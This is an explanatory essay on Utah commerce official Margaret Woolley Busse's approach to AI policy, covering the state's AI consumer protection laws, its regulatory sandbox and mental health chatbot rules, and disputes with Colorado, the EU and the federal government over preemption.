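# Margaret Woolley Busse on AI Innovation and Consumer Protection

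## 2024: Utah's AI law and the ideas behind it

Margaret Woolley Busse heads the Utah Department of Commerce. Since 2024 the department has housed the state's Office of AI Policy, which studies AI, recommends legislation and can let a company try out an AI product under relaxed rules. Busse believes a state can encourage AI and protect people from it at the same time. She thinks the state should enforce its ordinary consumer law against businesses that use AI, add narrow rules where it finds harm, and grant supervised, temporary exemptions where an old rule blocks a useful product.

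Busse's post at the Utah Department of Commerce shapes her argument. In *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026), the department describes itself as the state's licensing, registration and consumer protection agency for business and the professions. Its officials license therapists and physicians, and they pursue sellers who advertise fake closing-down sales or recommend unnecessary repairs. These powers affect how businesses treat their customers but hardly affect how engineers build AI models.

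Governor Spencer Cox appointed Busse executive director in January 2021, and her title is now commissioner. The Utah Governor's Office calls her the state's chief business regulator on its page *Margaret Busse*. According to the biography in the Pro-Human AI Initiative's *Pro-Human AI Task Force*, she had worked as a strategy consultant, at the US Treasury and at Harvard Business School, rather than in technology, and much of her early work in Utah was on making professional licences easier to get. She told Utah Business that AI policy "came into my lap" when she had no capacity to spare. She also said she grew up in a household hostile to regulation and has since come to think that well-made rules can open up a market.

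In June 2023, Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss assembled a task force of lawmakers, entrepreneurs, academics and state officials, including Busse, according to TechBuzz News (2024). She helped build the framework of the bill that followed, and Cullimore and Moss sponsored it.

### The lesson from social media

Busse has led Utah's legal action against TikTok, Meta and Snap over harm to minors, but such lawsuits come after the harm is done. "We haven't really solved the social media problem, and now we have this," she told Nally (2026) for *The trust factor*, as corrected by the news site KSL, which had first misquoted her. By "this" she meant generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. She thinks it involves the same business models as social media, in which companies collect data about their users and make money from it.

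Busse had this worry before Utah had an AI law. Beal-Cvetko (2023), in *Utah lawmakers, tech leaders discuss potential regulation of artificial intelligence*, reported her telling a panel that the trade in user data had gone "unfettered", and that in many ways it was too late to win the data back because the practice was "baked in" to the industry. Her point is largely about timing, because a regulator can punish a practice after an industry has grown up around it but will struggle to remove it.

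On the same panel, she also complained that legislators pass a law, consider the job done and then watch the technology change. Regulation, she said, has to be "relevant". Her concern here was outdated rules, whereas with social media it was that government had too few. Her answer to both is an office that watches the technology closely, which should notice missing rules as well as obsolete ones. In their op-ed *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, Cox and Busse (2025) likewise blame the harms of social media on delayed and fragmented policymaking.

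Someone who shares her view that the fault lay in collecting and selling data could still argue that the state should restrict those practices directly, which the 2024 law did not do. The law changed Utah's consumer privacy statute only by classifying "synthetic data" (data that an algorithm generates and that contains no personal data) as deidentified, which excludes it from the statute's definition of personal data. Utah first limited the sale of what users type into a chatbot in 2025, and only for mental health chatbots.

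### What the law asks of businesses

Cox signed the bill, SB 149, on March 13, 2024, and it took effect on May 1. The National Law Review, in *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024), described it as the first major state statute on private companies' use of AI and noted that the European Parliament had adopted the EU AI Act the day Cox signed it. The European law places general duties on developers and users of AI across many sectors. Utah's law is far narrower, and most of its obligations fit on two pages of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024).

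Under the law's central provision, a business that breaks any statute enforced by the Division of Consumer Protection, a unit of Busse's department, cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with either. The provision creates no new standard of conduct for AI. If a shop's chatbot promises a discount that does not exist, the shop has broken the law if the same false promise from a salesperson would have done so.

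Utah's list of deceptive practices covers what a supplier does "knowingly or intentionally", but a chatbot can invent a claim that nobody at the company intended or knew about. Legislators barred the company from blaming the chatbot, but they wrote no rule for deciding what the company knew when the chatbot made the claim. A parallel section of the criminal code is clearer about intention. Under that section, a person may be guilty of an offence committed with the aid of generative AI, or of one that the person intentionally prompted the AI to commit.

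SB 149 also set two disclosure duties:

- Any business using generative AI in dealings covered by the division's statutes had to tell a customer that the customer was talking to a machine, but only if the customer asked.
- Anyone providing the services of a regulated occupation, meaning one that needs a licence or certificate from the Department of Commerce, had to say so unprompted. The notice had to come aloud at the start of a conversation, or in an electronic message before a written exchange.

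The first duty was weak because customers who don't suspect they are dealing with a machine have no reason to ask. Legislators rewrote both duties in 2025, and ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* lists a disclosure-based safe harbour among the changes.

The division's director may impose a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation. The division can instead go to court, where a judge may impose the same fine, order the business to stop, and make it surrender what it earned, with the money going to the people it injured. A business that defies such an order can be fined up to $5,000 per violation. The law's text has no rule for counting violations, so one undisclosed chatbot could count as a single violation or as one for every customer who asked.

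### How a mitigation agreement works

The other half of SB 149 set up the Office of AI Policy and gave it the power to make exceptions through contracts called regulatory mitigation agreements. Utah's scheme is a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products under relaxed rules and official supervision. Zach Boyd, the mathematician who directs the office, told Stefanich (2024), for *'Trust in technology'*, that a company may want to do something that a fifty-year-old law forbids or that no law clearly covers. The office then arranges a trial, and the data from it help the state write a permanent rule.

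Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may apply for regulatory relief by naming the state rule blocking that use. For health care products, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists eight steps, from an informal conversation to a signature. The company first writes a proposal of two to ten pages, then a longer one of twenty to fifty pages or more. Outside clinical and technical reviewers read the longer proposal. The company also gives officials a working version of the product so they can try to make it fail.

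The applicant has to satisfy the office on five points:

- It has the technical skill to run the product responsibly.
- It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
- The product offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rule.
- It has an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks.
- The size and length of the test are in proportion to them.

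The office cannot grant relief alone. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. That agency is most often the Division of Professional Licensing, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Under the 2024 law, an agreement between the state and a company mainly softened penalties. It could give the company time to fix a breach before any fine, lower civil fines, set terms on when the company must repay users, and include "other terms" to suit the product. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, 2026, explicitly allows an agreement to let a company use its AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The amendments also removed the item on repaying users and added a milder option, the joint interpretation agreement, in which the state and the company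 settle how an unclear rule applies. Neither kind of agreement covers federal law.

In return, the company accepts terms that the agreement must spell out. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, lists these terms as limits on the scope of use, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reports that the office can audit. Regular audits became compulsory in 2026, but the legislature also repealed a section that required every participant to report any consumer harm or privacy breach immediately. Any such duty now depends on each company's agreement. The office still asks health care companies for monthly data on adverse events and keeps a channel open for urgent reports, so the repeal may make little practical difference.

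An agreement lasts up to twelve months. In 2024 the office could extend it once, by another twelve months. It can now extend it twice, for a maximum of three years. The office may end an agreement at any time for any reason, and the company has no property right to stay in the programme. A company that breaks the law or its agreement faces immediate removal and the usual civil and criminal penalties.

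Any legal requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify remains in force. The office takes a narrow view of its power, holding that its agreements affect only enforcement by state agencies and that patients keep their right to sue for malpractice. It also bars participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms of use, and requires them to carry insurance for such claims or set money aside. These last protections are sound, but they come from contracts that the office drafts, and a later director could draft them differently. The state accepts no liability for what a participant does.

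The chapter containing the office, its research programme and the agreements also has an end date. SB 149 originally set its repeal for May 1, 2025, but the date is now July 1, 2027, according to the Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025). The Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), a staff list from April 2026, includes the chapter among the provisions that lapse without formal review unless legislators act in their 2027 session. The consumer rules would survive, because the Utah Legislature (2025) placed the current version in a separate chapter with no repeal date. A twelve-month agreement signed after July 1, 2026 would outlast the law that authorised it, and the chapter has no provision for that case.

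### Three objectives and one tension

At the office's public launch on July 8, 2024, Busse named three objectives: foster innovation, protect the public, and observe and learn. The task force had settled on them before the bill existed, and a separate part of the law addresses each one.

Mitigation agreements support innovation. The ban on blaming the AI, the disclosure duties and the fines provide most of the protection for consumers, and the Division of Consumer Protection enforces all three. Busse described the office's two main functions as offering regulatory relief and studying policy, so it helps protect the public through the safeguards it negotiates and the laws it recommends.

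The office observes and learns through its research programme, the learning laboratory. It picks a policy question, consults companies, academics and other agencies, and reports to a legislative committee before November 30 each year with any bills it recommends. At the launch, Cox said the practical reason for this arrangement was that Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, as TownLift reported in *Utah launches 'first-in-the-nation' Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024). The laboratory's first subject was generative AI in mental health care. Busse wanted to know which of a chatbot's activities should need a licence and what protection people need for the intimate things they tell it. The first applicant for mitigation, a start-up called ElizaChat, worked in the same field. The mitigation agreements also inform the research, because each one requires a company to show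 the state how its product performs.

The same department therefore fines businesses for what their AI does and excuses other businesses from state rules. On paper these roles are compatible, because using AI does not by itself earn a business leniency, and a company with an agreement gets relief only from the rule its contract names. The two roles also usually involve different kinds of rules. Consumer law forbids deceiving customers, whoever does it, while licensing law governs who may provide a service. SB 149 kept licensing law in force for AI, so nobody may deliver a licensed service through generative AI without meeting the occupation's requirements. In practice, the state has set aside rules of this kind. When it let the company Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, the agreement suspended enforcement of professional licensing rules and waived no other law, according to the Foundation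 for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*.

However, the statute lets the office grant relief from more than licensing rules. The relief it lists includes reduced civil fines, with no exception for fines under consumer law. It is enough that a rule might impede the applicant's product and that the benefits "may outweigh" the risks. The applicant does not have to prove that the rule is outdated, although Busse, Boyd and Cox all justify the programme as relief from outdated rules. Age alone is a poor guide to whether a rule is still useful. A requirement that a physician approve each prescription is old, but it also protects patients.

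In *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the likely benefits must outweigh the risks. This test is stricter than the law's "may", but it is only the office's policy. The second signature is also a weaker check than it first appears, because the Division of Professional Licensing, which most often provides it, is part of the Department of Commerce, as is the office, and both answer to Busse.

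## 2024 to mid-2025: mental health chatbots and the case against comprehensive laws

On December 2, 2024, the Office of AI Policy announced its first mitigation agreement, with ElizaChat. Schools can offer the company's app to teenagers who want to talk about relationships, emotions and goals. Utah's licensing rule was an obstacle because only licensed professionals may practise mental health therapy there, and a chatbot talking to an unhappy teenager can drift into therapy without the company intending it.

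The agreement gave ElizaChat modest relief. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the company got 30 days to fix the problem whenever its app held a conversation that only a licensed therapist may lead. The agreement did not authorise the app to give therapy, and consumer protection law still applied.

In return, the company had to refer severe cases to trusted adults and connect a user with a licensed therapist when a conversation went too far. It agreed to begin with trusted testers, including the office, and to add users gradually. The Utah Department of Commerce's *ElizaChat* also lists parental consent, topic limits, clear notice that the app is AI, and regular reports to the state.

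The department's page describes a phased rollout in school districts, intended to test how well the app recognises distress and how reliably it calls in a professional. The page includes no results and no count of the students who have used the app. Because ElizaChat is not meant to provide therapy, even excellent results would not show whether a chatbot can do so safely.

### From a study to a law

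In an October 2025 webinar, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Policy*, Busse explained why the learning laboratory had begun with mental health. Her staff had wanted an important subject that they could finish before the next legislative session. She had read about therapy chatbots recommending suicide. She also saw that care was in short supply and that the licensing law let the state pursue any company offering a therapy chatbot, because "we don't issue licenses to bots".

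The office surveyed licensed professionals, held listening sessions and ran focus groups. Boyd and the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy later wrote up the review, and the Huntsman Mental Health Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI* summarises their findings. Clinicians tended to stress harm and professional risk, while people who had lived with mental illness talked more about access and feeling in control. Boyd said their account of their own interests differed sharply from their caregivers'. The review also raised the concern that strict rules might push people towards general-purpose chatbots with fewer safeguards.

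Busse and Boyd told legislators in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) that about 5% of Utah therapists had reported harm to clients from AI. The figure shows that some therapists had seen harm, but it is a poor measure of how common harm is because it counts therapists rather than users and leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot because they have no therapist.

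They proposed consumer protections for users, guidance for therapists who use AI, and a safe harbour (legal protection for companies that meet set standards) for developers of the more ambitious chatbots. Cox and Busse later wrote that these recommendations "became" HB 452. That is slightly overstated, because the bill has no rules for therapists who use AI. Boyd had told Pluribus News' *Q&A* that no new law was necessary for therapists' use of AI, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued its advice to them as a guidance letter.

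The order of events matters for Busse's larger argument because mitigation trials are supposed to supply data for permanent rules. The office had finished its study and settled its recommendations by the time ElizaChat's agreement was announced, and the pilot had not yet begun, so its results cannot have shaped the proposals. Busse said only that a therapy chatbot company's request for relief had helped to inform the law. Officials learned from the request where the licensing rule got in the way, and they learned the rest from the consultation.

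### What HB 452 requires

The Utah Legislature unanimously passed HB 452, which took effect on May 7, 2025. The law covers generative AI that holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. It does not cover apps that only play scripted meditations or tools that only match people with a human therapist. In most cases, it also does not cover general-purpose chatbots, although the office's slides had cited a suicide linked to one such product, Character AI, as evidence of rising harm.

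A supplier must make the chatbot state clearly that it is AI and not a human. The chatbot must do this before the user first gets access, at the start of any conversation after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.

The supplier may not sell or share what users type, or health information that identifies them. In the webinar, Busse summarised the rule as "just period, full stop", but the law has exceptions for health information. A health care provider may request it with the user's consent, a health plan may receive it at the user's request, and a contractor may receive what it needs to make the chatbot work, under federal health privacy standards. These exceptions are reasonable, and none allows the supplier to sell transcripts to data brokers.

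Advertising remains legal inside the conversation if the chatbot labels it and discloses any sponsorship. But the supplier may not use a person's words to choose which product to advertise or how to present it, so a user who mentions insomnia should not see an advertisement for sleeping pills as a result. This is the part of the law closest to Busse's complaint about social media, because it removes some of the profit in collecting intimate data. At a panel in January 2025, she said that AI's default business model "doesn't have to be surveillance-driven", according to TechBuzz News (2025).

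The Division of Consumer Protection enforces these rules with the same fines and court remedies as under SB 149. If the division wins in court, the company pays the state's legal and investigative costs. The law gives users no new right to sue.

The safe harbour for developers is an affirmative defence, meaning that the company has to prove it qualifies. The defence applies only to actions under the state's professional licensing law, such as a charge of practising therapy without a licence. It does not protect a company that sells transcripts or hides an advertisement.

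A supplier qualifies only if it wrote a policy, filed it with the Division of Professional Licensing and was following it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the underlying AI models, the training data and its efforts to make the product accurate and safe. The policy must describe fifteen procedures. Among other things, the company must involve licensed therapists in development, respond in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and put users' mental health ahead of engagement or profit. It must also test the chatbot before release, and regularly afterwards, to ensure it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. This standard is demanding, and the law includes no method for measuring whether a chatbot meets it.

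The final bill was weaker than the proposals in some ways and stronger in another. Busse and Boyd had suggested that developers of advanced chatbots owe their customers a duty of care, and that a third party audit their safety. Legislators left out the duty and made outside audits optional. The office had also proposed, as a consumer protection, that companies put well-being ahead of engagement. The bill made this a condition of the defence, so a company that never claims the defence need not do it. But the office had wanted the safe harbour to block certain negligence claims as well, and the enacted defence does not, so an injured user's ordinary right to sue is unchanged.

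### A narrower duty to disclose

In the same session, the Utah Legislature cut back the disclosure duties it had created a year earlier by passing SB 226, the *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025). An ordinary business now has to tell customers they are talking to AI only if they make a "clear and unambiguous request" to know.

People in licensed occupations now have to disclose their use of generative AI without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions, which involve sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. A therapist has to disclose it, but a barber whose chatbot suggests haircuts probably doesn't. Senator Cullimore, who sponsored both laws, thought the original wording covered many businesses whose use of AI was unlikely to do much harm, according to Davis Polk's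 *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*.

SB 226 also protects a business from enforcement of the disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it. This is a sensible incentive, because a company that labels its chatbot openly does not have to worry about whether a question was clear enough, or a conversation risky enough, to require disclosure.

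The rule that a business cannot blame its AI did not change. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* describes the kind of case that the rule suits. Robert Brown's air conditioner had failed, and his home warranty company's chatbot promised him $3,000. When the money did not arrive, an employee told him that the week-old AI was "miscommunicating to a lot of people". The company paid after a KSL reporter contacted it. Brown could complain because he knew what the chatbot had promised and what he had received.

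### The argument of June 2025

Five weeks after HB 452 took effect, Cox and Busse presented it as proof of their approach. They blame governments for acting too late on social media, but also warn that premature or overly broad regulation can "choke off" an innovation before it reaches its potential. They conclude that the state should study particular uses of AI, respond to the effects it finds, and avoid mandates on how companies develop AI systems.

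The op-ed gives more support for its warning about regulating too late than for its warning about regulating too early. It cites invasive data collection and damage to young people's mental health as harms of delay. On haste, it says only that "we've seen before" how this happens, and it names no product or industry that early regulation destroyed. The unanimous vote for HB 452 and its backing from developers and consumer advocates show that the bill was a good compromise, but they could not yet show that it protected anyone.

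It is also hard to regulate AI's effects without regulating how it is built, and in HB 452 Utah addressed both, in a field it considered dangerous enough to justify doing so. To qualify for the law's defence, a company must document its training data, involve therapists in the design process and test the product before release. These conditions are voluntary, but a company whose chatbot comes close to therapy has a strong reason to accept them, because it otherwise risks a charge of unlicensed practice.

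The op-ed mentions neither the EU AI Act nor Colorado's 2024 AI Act, so its contrast with comprehensive laws is implied. Busse did not name them in the October webinar either, but said that Utah was "not trying to regulate the full development of an LLM" (a large language model, the technology behind chatbots) and preferred rules for specific applications. The published summary of her June 2025 interview on the NatSec Tech podcast, SCSP's *Episode 78* (2025), covers Utah's three objectives and its chatbot work but does not mention another government's law. The Utah Department of Commerce's *News and Media* gives only the title of a panel on AI governance at that month's AI+ Expo.

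Boyd was more direct when Pluribus News asked him about comprehensive bills in other states. He said that turning AI into a regulated industry was "premature and kind of overreach at this stage", and he worried about killing a technology that was still immature.

### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job candidates based on their applications, and an employer uses it to decide whom to interview. The tool turns out to mark down qualified older applicants.

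Euronews (2025) explains that the EU AI Act classes software that analyses CVs as "high-risk". Most of the duties fall on the developer and apply before the tool goes on sale. The developer must assess and reduce risks, examine the training data for bias, document the system and design it so people can oversee it. The employer must then use the tool as instructed, monitor it and tell applicants about it. Regulators can fine either company for breaching its duties. A rejected applicant who wants compensation generally has to rely on discrimination law.

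Colorado's 2024 law borrowed some of its definitions from the European one. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, described it on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026) as "really asking" companies "to try." The developer of an AI hiring tool, for example, would have had to assess the tool's risks and disclose information about its training. An employer using the tool would have had to tell applicants that a system was making the decision, give reasons and let them correct false information or appeal. Both companies had a duty of reasonable care, and the law required annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and a company that found and fixed its own error had a defence.

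Utah places no AI-specific duty on either company before the tool goes into use. SB 226 would not normally require the employer to reveal the tool even if an applicant asked, because applying for a job is not a consumer transaction. The rule against blaming the AI does not apply either, because it covers only statutes that the Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Those include laws on health spas, pawnshops and ticket resale, but none on employment discrimination. The older applicants would have to rely on general discrimination law, which usually means a claim against the employer.

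The laws therefore distribute costs differently. Europe makes the developer pay for testing even if its tool is unbiased, though the developer can pass that cost on to customers. Colorado's 2024 law would have divided the work between developer and employer. Utah spares both that expense, which saves careful companies money, but if the tool is biased, rejected applicants bear the loss until one of them proves a case.

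So far the European and Colorado duties have mostly not been put into practice. The EU's rules for hiring tools were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. That law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the hiring rules as December 2, 2027. The AI Act remains in force, and the amendments also added new categories of prohibited AI, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

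Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators first delayed it from February to June 2026 amid heavy lobbying, which Tech Policy Press covered in *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025). xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, then sued to block it. The US Justice Department joined xAI's side in April 2026, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement three days later, according to LawFuel. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

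Colorado's replacement law drops the annual impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It still protects job applicants more than Utah law does. According to Mondaq, an employer whose tool contributes to a rejection must explain the decision and, if the applicant asks, offer a meaningful human review. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

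### Discrimination that no applicant can see

Robert Brown could see that a chatbot had broken its promise, but a rejected job applicant usually sees only the rejection. She may not know that software ranked her, and she cannot compare her score with anyone else's. One low score would prove little anyway, because this kind of bias shows up only across hundreds or thousands of applications. The employer and the developer have those records, but neither has much reason to look for a pattern that could expose it to a lawsuit.

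This is the best argument for comprehensive laws, and it applies beyond hiring. Colorado's 2024 law also covered decisions about housing, education and health care, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. In all these areas, a system that relies on complaints will miss harm that victims cannot detect. A duty to test for bias produces evidence that would otherwise not exist.

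Pluribus News raised a version of this with Boyd, noting that AI was already screening résumés. He was sympathetic, but replied that existing laws were "fairly adequate" in many cases because employment discrimination is already illegal. He did not address how anyone would discover the discrimination. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade some employers to test their tools, but it will be weaker when discrimination is harder to notice.

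A better reply for Utah is that Colorado's broad 2024 law never took effect. A person whom a biased tool rejected in Denver in 2025 got no more help from it than someone in Salt Lake City did. Meanwhile, Utah's chatbot law passed without opposition and took effect within months. A narrow rule in force protects more people than a broad one that legislators keep postponing. But since Colorado's law never took effect, it does not confirm that broad rules choke innovation. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the law would drive companies out of the state, but that was a prediction by the businesses that would have had to comply.

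Busse's approach would allow a narrow law on hiring tools. The state could require employers to compare how their software treats different groups and report the results, which would regulate the tool's effects and leave its design to the developer. HB 452 already calls for companies seeking its legal defence to take measures against discriminatory treatment of users. But the learning laboratory studies only a few subjects at a time, so it may take a long time to reach a harm that draws few complaints. The office's early list for 2025 included education, health care, data privacy, deepfakes and a broader safe harbour for developers, and the op-ed added insurance and AI companions, but neither included hiring.

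## June 2025 to late 2026: what states and the federal government should each do

In May 2025, weeks after Utah's chatbot law took effect, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped the state from enforcing it. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the moratorium covered "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The few exceptions included "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like anything else.

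The institute compares the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating a short list of subjects: airlines' rates, routes and services. The moratorium would have covered nearly everything a state might want to regulate about AI in particular.

The moratorium would have blocked enforcement of HB 452, which applies only to AI chatbots, and of the duties to disclose AI. Utah's ordinary law against deceiving customers would have survived. The ban on blaming the AI was harder to classify because it belongs to consumer law but mentions only generative AI. Mitigation agreements would probably have been safe, since a state that waives its own rule isn't enforcing it. The moratorium would therefore have left in place the part of Busse's approach that helps companies and removed much of the part that protects their customers.

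Senators softened the ban so that states would have had to pause enforcement of their AI laws only if they wanted to qualify for $500 million in AI infrastructure grants. Deseret News (2025) reported that Cox still thought the bill could undo Utah's policies but agreed that a "hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country fall behind. He hoped the final text would allow "smart" regulation like Utah's and prevent bad regulation, but a court could not apply that distinction. Senator Cullimore's distinction was more usable. He thought Congress could appropriately restrict "foundational" regulation, meaning state limits on the kind of technology companies may develop. Utah had no such limits, but he feared that the moratorium's wording was broad enough to cover its laws.

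Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, wrote a letter opposing the moratorium, and 62 Utah legislators, including Cullimore, joined the letter. According to the Republican Governors Association, Cox signed another letter opposing the moratorium, from Republican governors, that cited Utah's disclosure law as an example of sensible reform. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* attributes the removal to opposition from both parties.

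### What Busse wanted from Washington

A week before the vote, Busse gave an interview for KSL NewsRadio's *As federal government seeks AI moratorium, Utah offers alternative model* (2025). She listed the three objectives she had named at the office's launch and said, "that's the model we think should be adopted nationally." She added that many states had already copied Utah's legislation. KSL's reporter paraphrased her as hoping that Washington would consider this approach rather than impose a moratorium.

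Her proposal leaves open what states may do. Congress could create a federal office like Utah's and either let every state keep its AI laws or block them all. In their op-ed that month, Cox and Busse called for "better coordination" because both levels of government shape the use of AI in education, health and public services. That implies a continuing role for states, but not who prevails when they disagree with the federal government.

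### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump next tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He was right, but lawsuits and lost funding can still discourage states from passing or enforcing AI laws.

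The order also called for recommendations for a federal law that would leave states free to legislate on child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own use of AI. Cullimore said this "seriously decreases my concerns" (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*). He thought Trump had California, Colorado and New York in mind because they were trying to regulate the AI models themselves. PYMNTS reported that the Commerce Department later singled out laws in the same three states. Fiefia supported a national framework but objected to threatening states' funding "with no federal standard to replace it with".

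Cullimore was relieved by an exception that, as Cabrera describes it, applied to the recommendations for Congress. It did not guarantee that the administration would leave a state's child safety bills alone in the meantime.

### A national framework and a role for states

A week after the order, *National Review* published an op-ed by Cox, Busse and Jefferson Moss, who had left the legislature to run the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity. According to the *News & Media* page of Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative, the op-ed's subtitle calls a strong national AI framework "essential" and says states can help ensure that AI deployment strengthens families, workers and human agency. The officials warned about AI companions that offer teenagers romantic or sexual content, according to the summary in Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human*. They also argued that guardrails, "done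 right", can accelerate innovation.

This is compatible with what Busse said in June. She wanted Washington to copy Utah's way of making rules, and the op-ed adds a call for a national framework. Someone can want both and still oppose a moratorium, which offered neither. But the emphasis changed. In June, Utah's officials were defending state laws against Congress. By December, three of them were asking for federal action, a week after an order that threatened those laws.

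The word "deployment" in the subtitle suggests a division close to Cullimore's, in which the federal government deals with how companies build AI and states deal with how businesses use it on their residents. Cox had drawn a similar line earlier that month at an AI summit hosted by Busse's department. According to the Daily Herald, he said that government should not tell companies how to develop the technology, but that it becomes the government's business when a company gives his child "a sexualized chat bot". The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a compatible split, in which the federal government would have the main role in defence, cybersecurity and preventing biological and chemical weapons.

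That distinction is hard to maintain in the case Cox chose. A state can forbid sexual conversations with minors as a rule about use, but a developer may have to retrain or filter its model to comply. "Framework" is also ambiguous. It could mean a federal minimum that states may exceed, which would leave HB 452 in place, or a single standard that replaces state law, which might override it. Utah Policy's summary does not indicate which one the three officials wanted.

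### Why a lenient state may gain little

The best argument for preemption applies even to states with light rules. A company selling one AI model nationwide has little reason to build a version for each state, so it tends to build for the strictest one. *Winning the AI Future*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that without preemption a handful of states will set AI policy for everyone, as California has done with environmental standards. It attributes a quarter of all pending AI bills to California, New York, Illinois and Colorado. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told a House Judiciary subcommittee that America's lead in AI was uncertain partly because the split between state and federal authority was unsettled. He drew his answer from the founders' decision to replace the Articles of Confederation, a loose league of states, with the Constitution.

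On this view, Utah's sandbox is worth little because Utah can waive only its own rules. A developer that has to redesign its model for California would still have to do so after signing an agreement with Utah.

That is a good argument about building models, but it does not apply to the products that Utah's sandbox has attracted. ElizaChat's obstacle was Utah's own licensing law, and a federal law overriding California's rules on AI models would not have removed it. Therapists and physicians already work under a different licensing system in each state, and a company can start in one state and expand later. The argument also implies that Utah's residents may get safer models from rules that other states wrote and enforce.

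Opponents of preemption usually argue that states learn faster and can protect children sooner. Fiefia says states are more nimble than the federal government, and the record on speed supports him. Utah had a chatbot law in force ten months after opening its AI office. In Congress, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress can act when a harm is specific enough. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

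The evidence that states learn faster is weaker. Ohio or Congress can learn from an experiment in Utah only if Utah publishes the results, and the Department of Commerce's page on ElizaChat has none. Utah has shown that a state can legislate quickly after consulting people, which is useful, but other states could have done that without a sandbox.

### The White House and HB 286

Fiefia's HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *AI Transparency Act*, tested how much freedom the administration would leave to a friendly state. The bill would have required developers of certain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to write, publish and carry out plans for public safety and child protection. It would also have protected employees who reported safety concerns.

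On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to Cullimore that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Utah's light touch, which Pluribus News had suggested might spare it a clash with Trump, did not prevent one once a Utah bill covered the companies that build the models. The White House opposed the bill even though it included child protection plans and the December order made an exception for child safety.

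KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Cox objected to the pressure a week later in Washington. Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026) reported that he saw the logic of seeking American dominance in AI but would not give up state safety laws for it. He was defending the state's right to legislate, not necessarily every part of the bill.

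HB 286 failed. State senator Daniel McCay, whom Fiefia was challenging in a Republican primary, welcomed the result, telling the Butler Eagle that the bill went well beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". That seems exaggerated, because the bill's duties would have applied to developers of frontier models, not to a Utah start-up that builds an app on another company's model.

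Busse's op-ed with Cox does not make clear whether she supported or opposed HB 286. She and Cox reject mandates on how companies create AI systems, but HB 286 would have required developers to publish safety plans and carry them out, which is closer to a disclosure requirement than to a design standard.

### A federal sandbox

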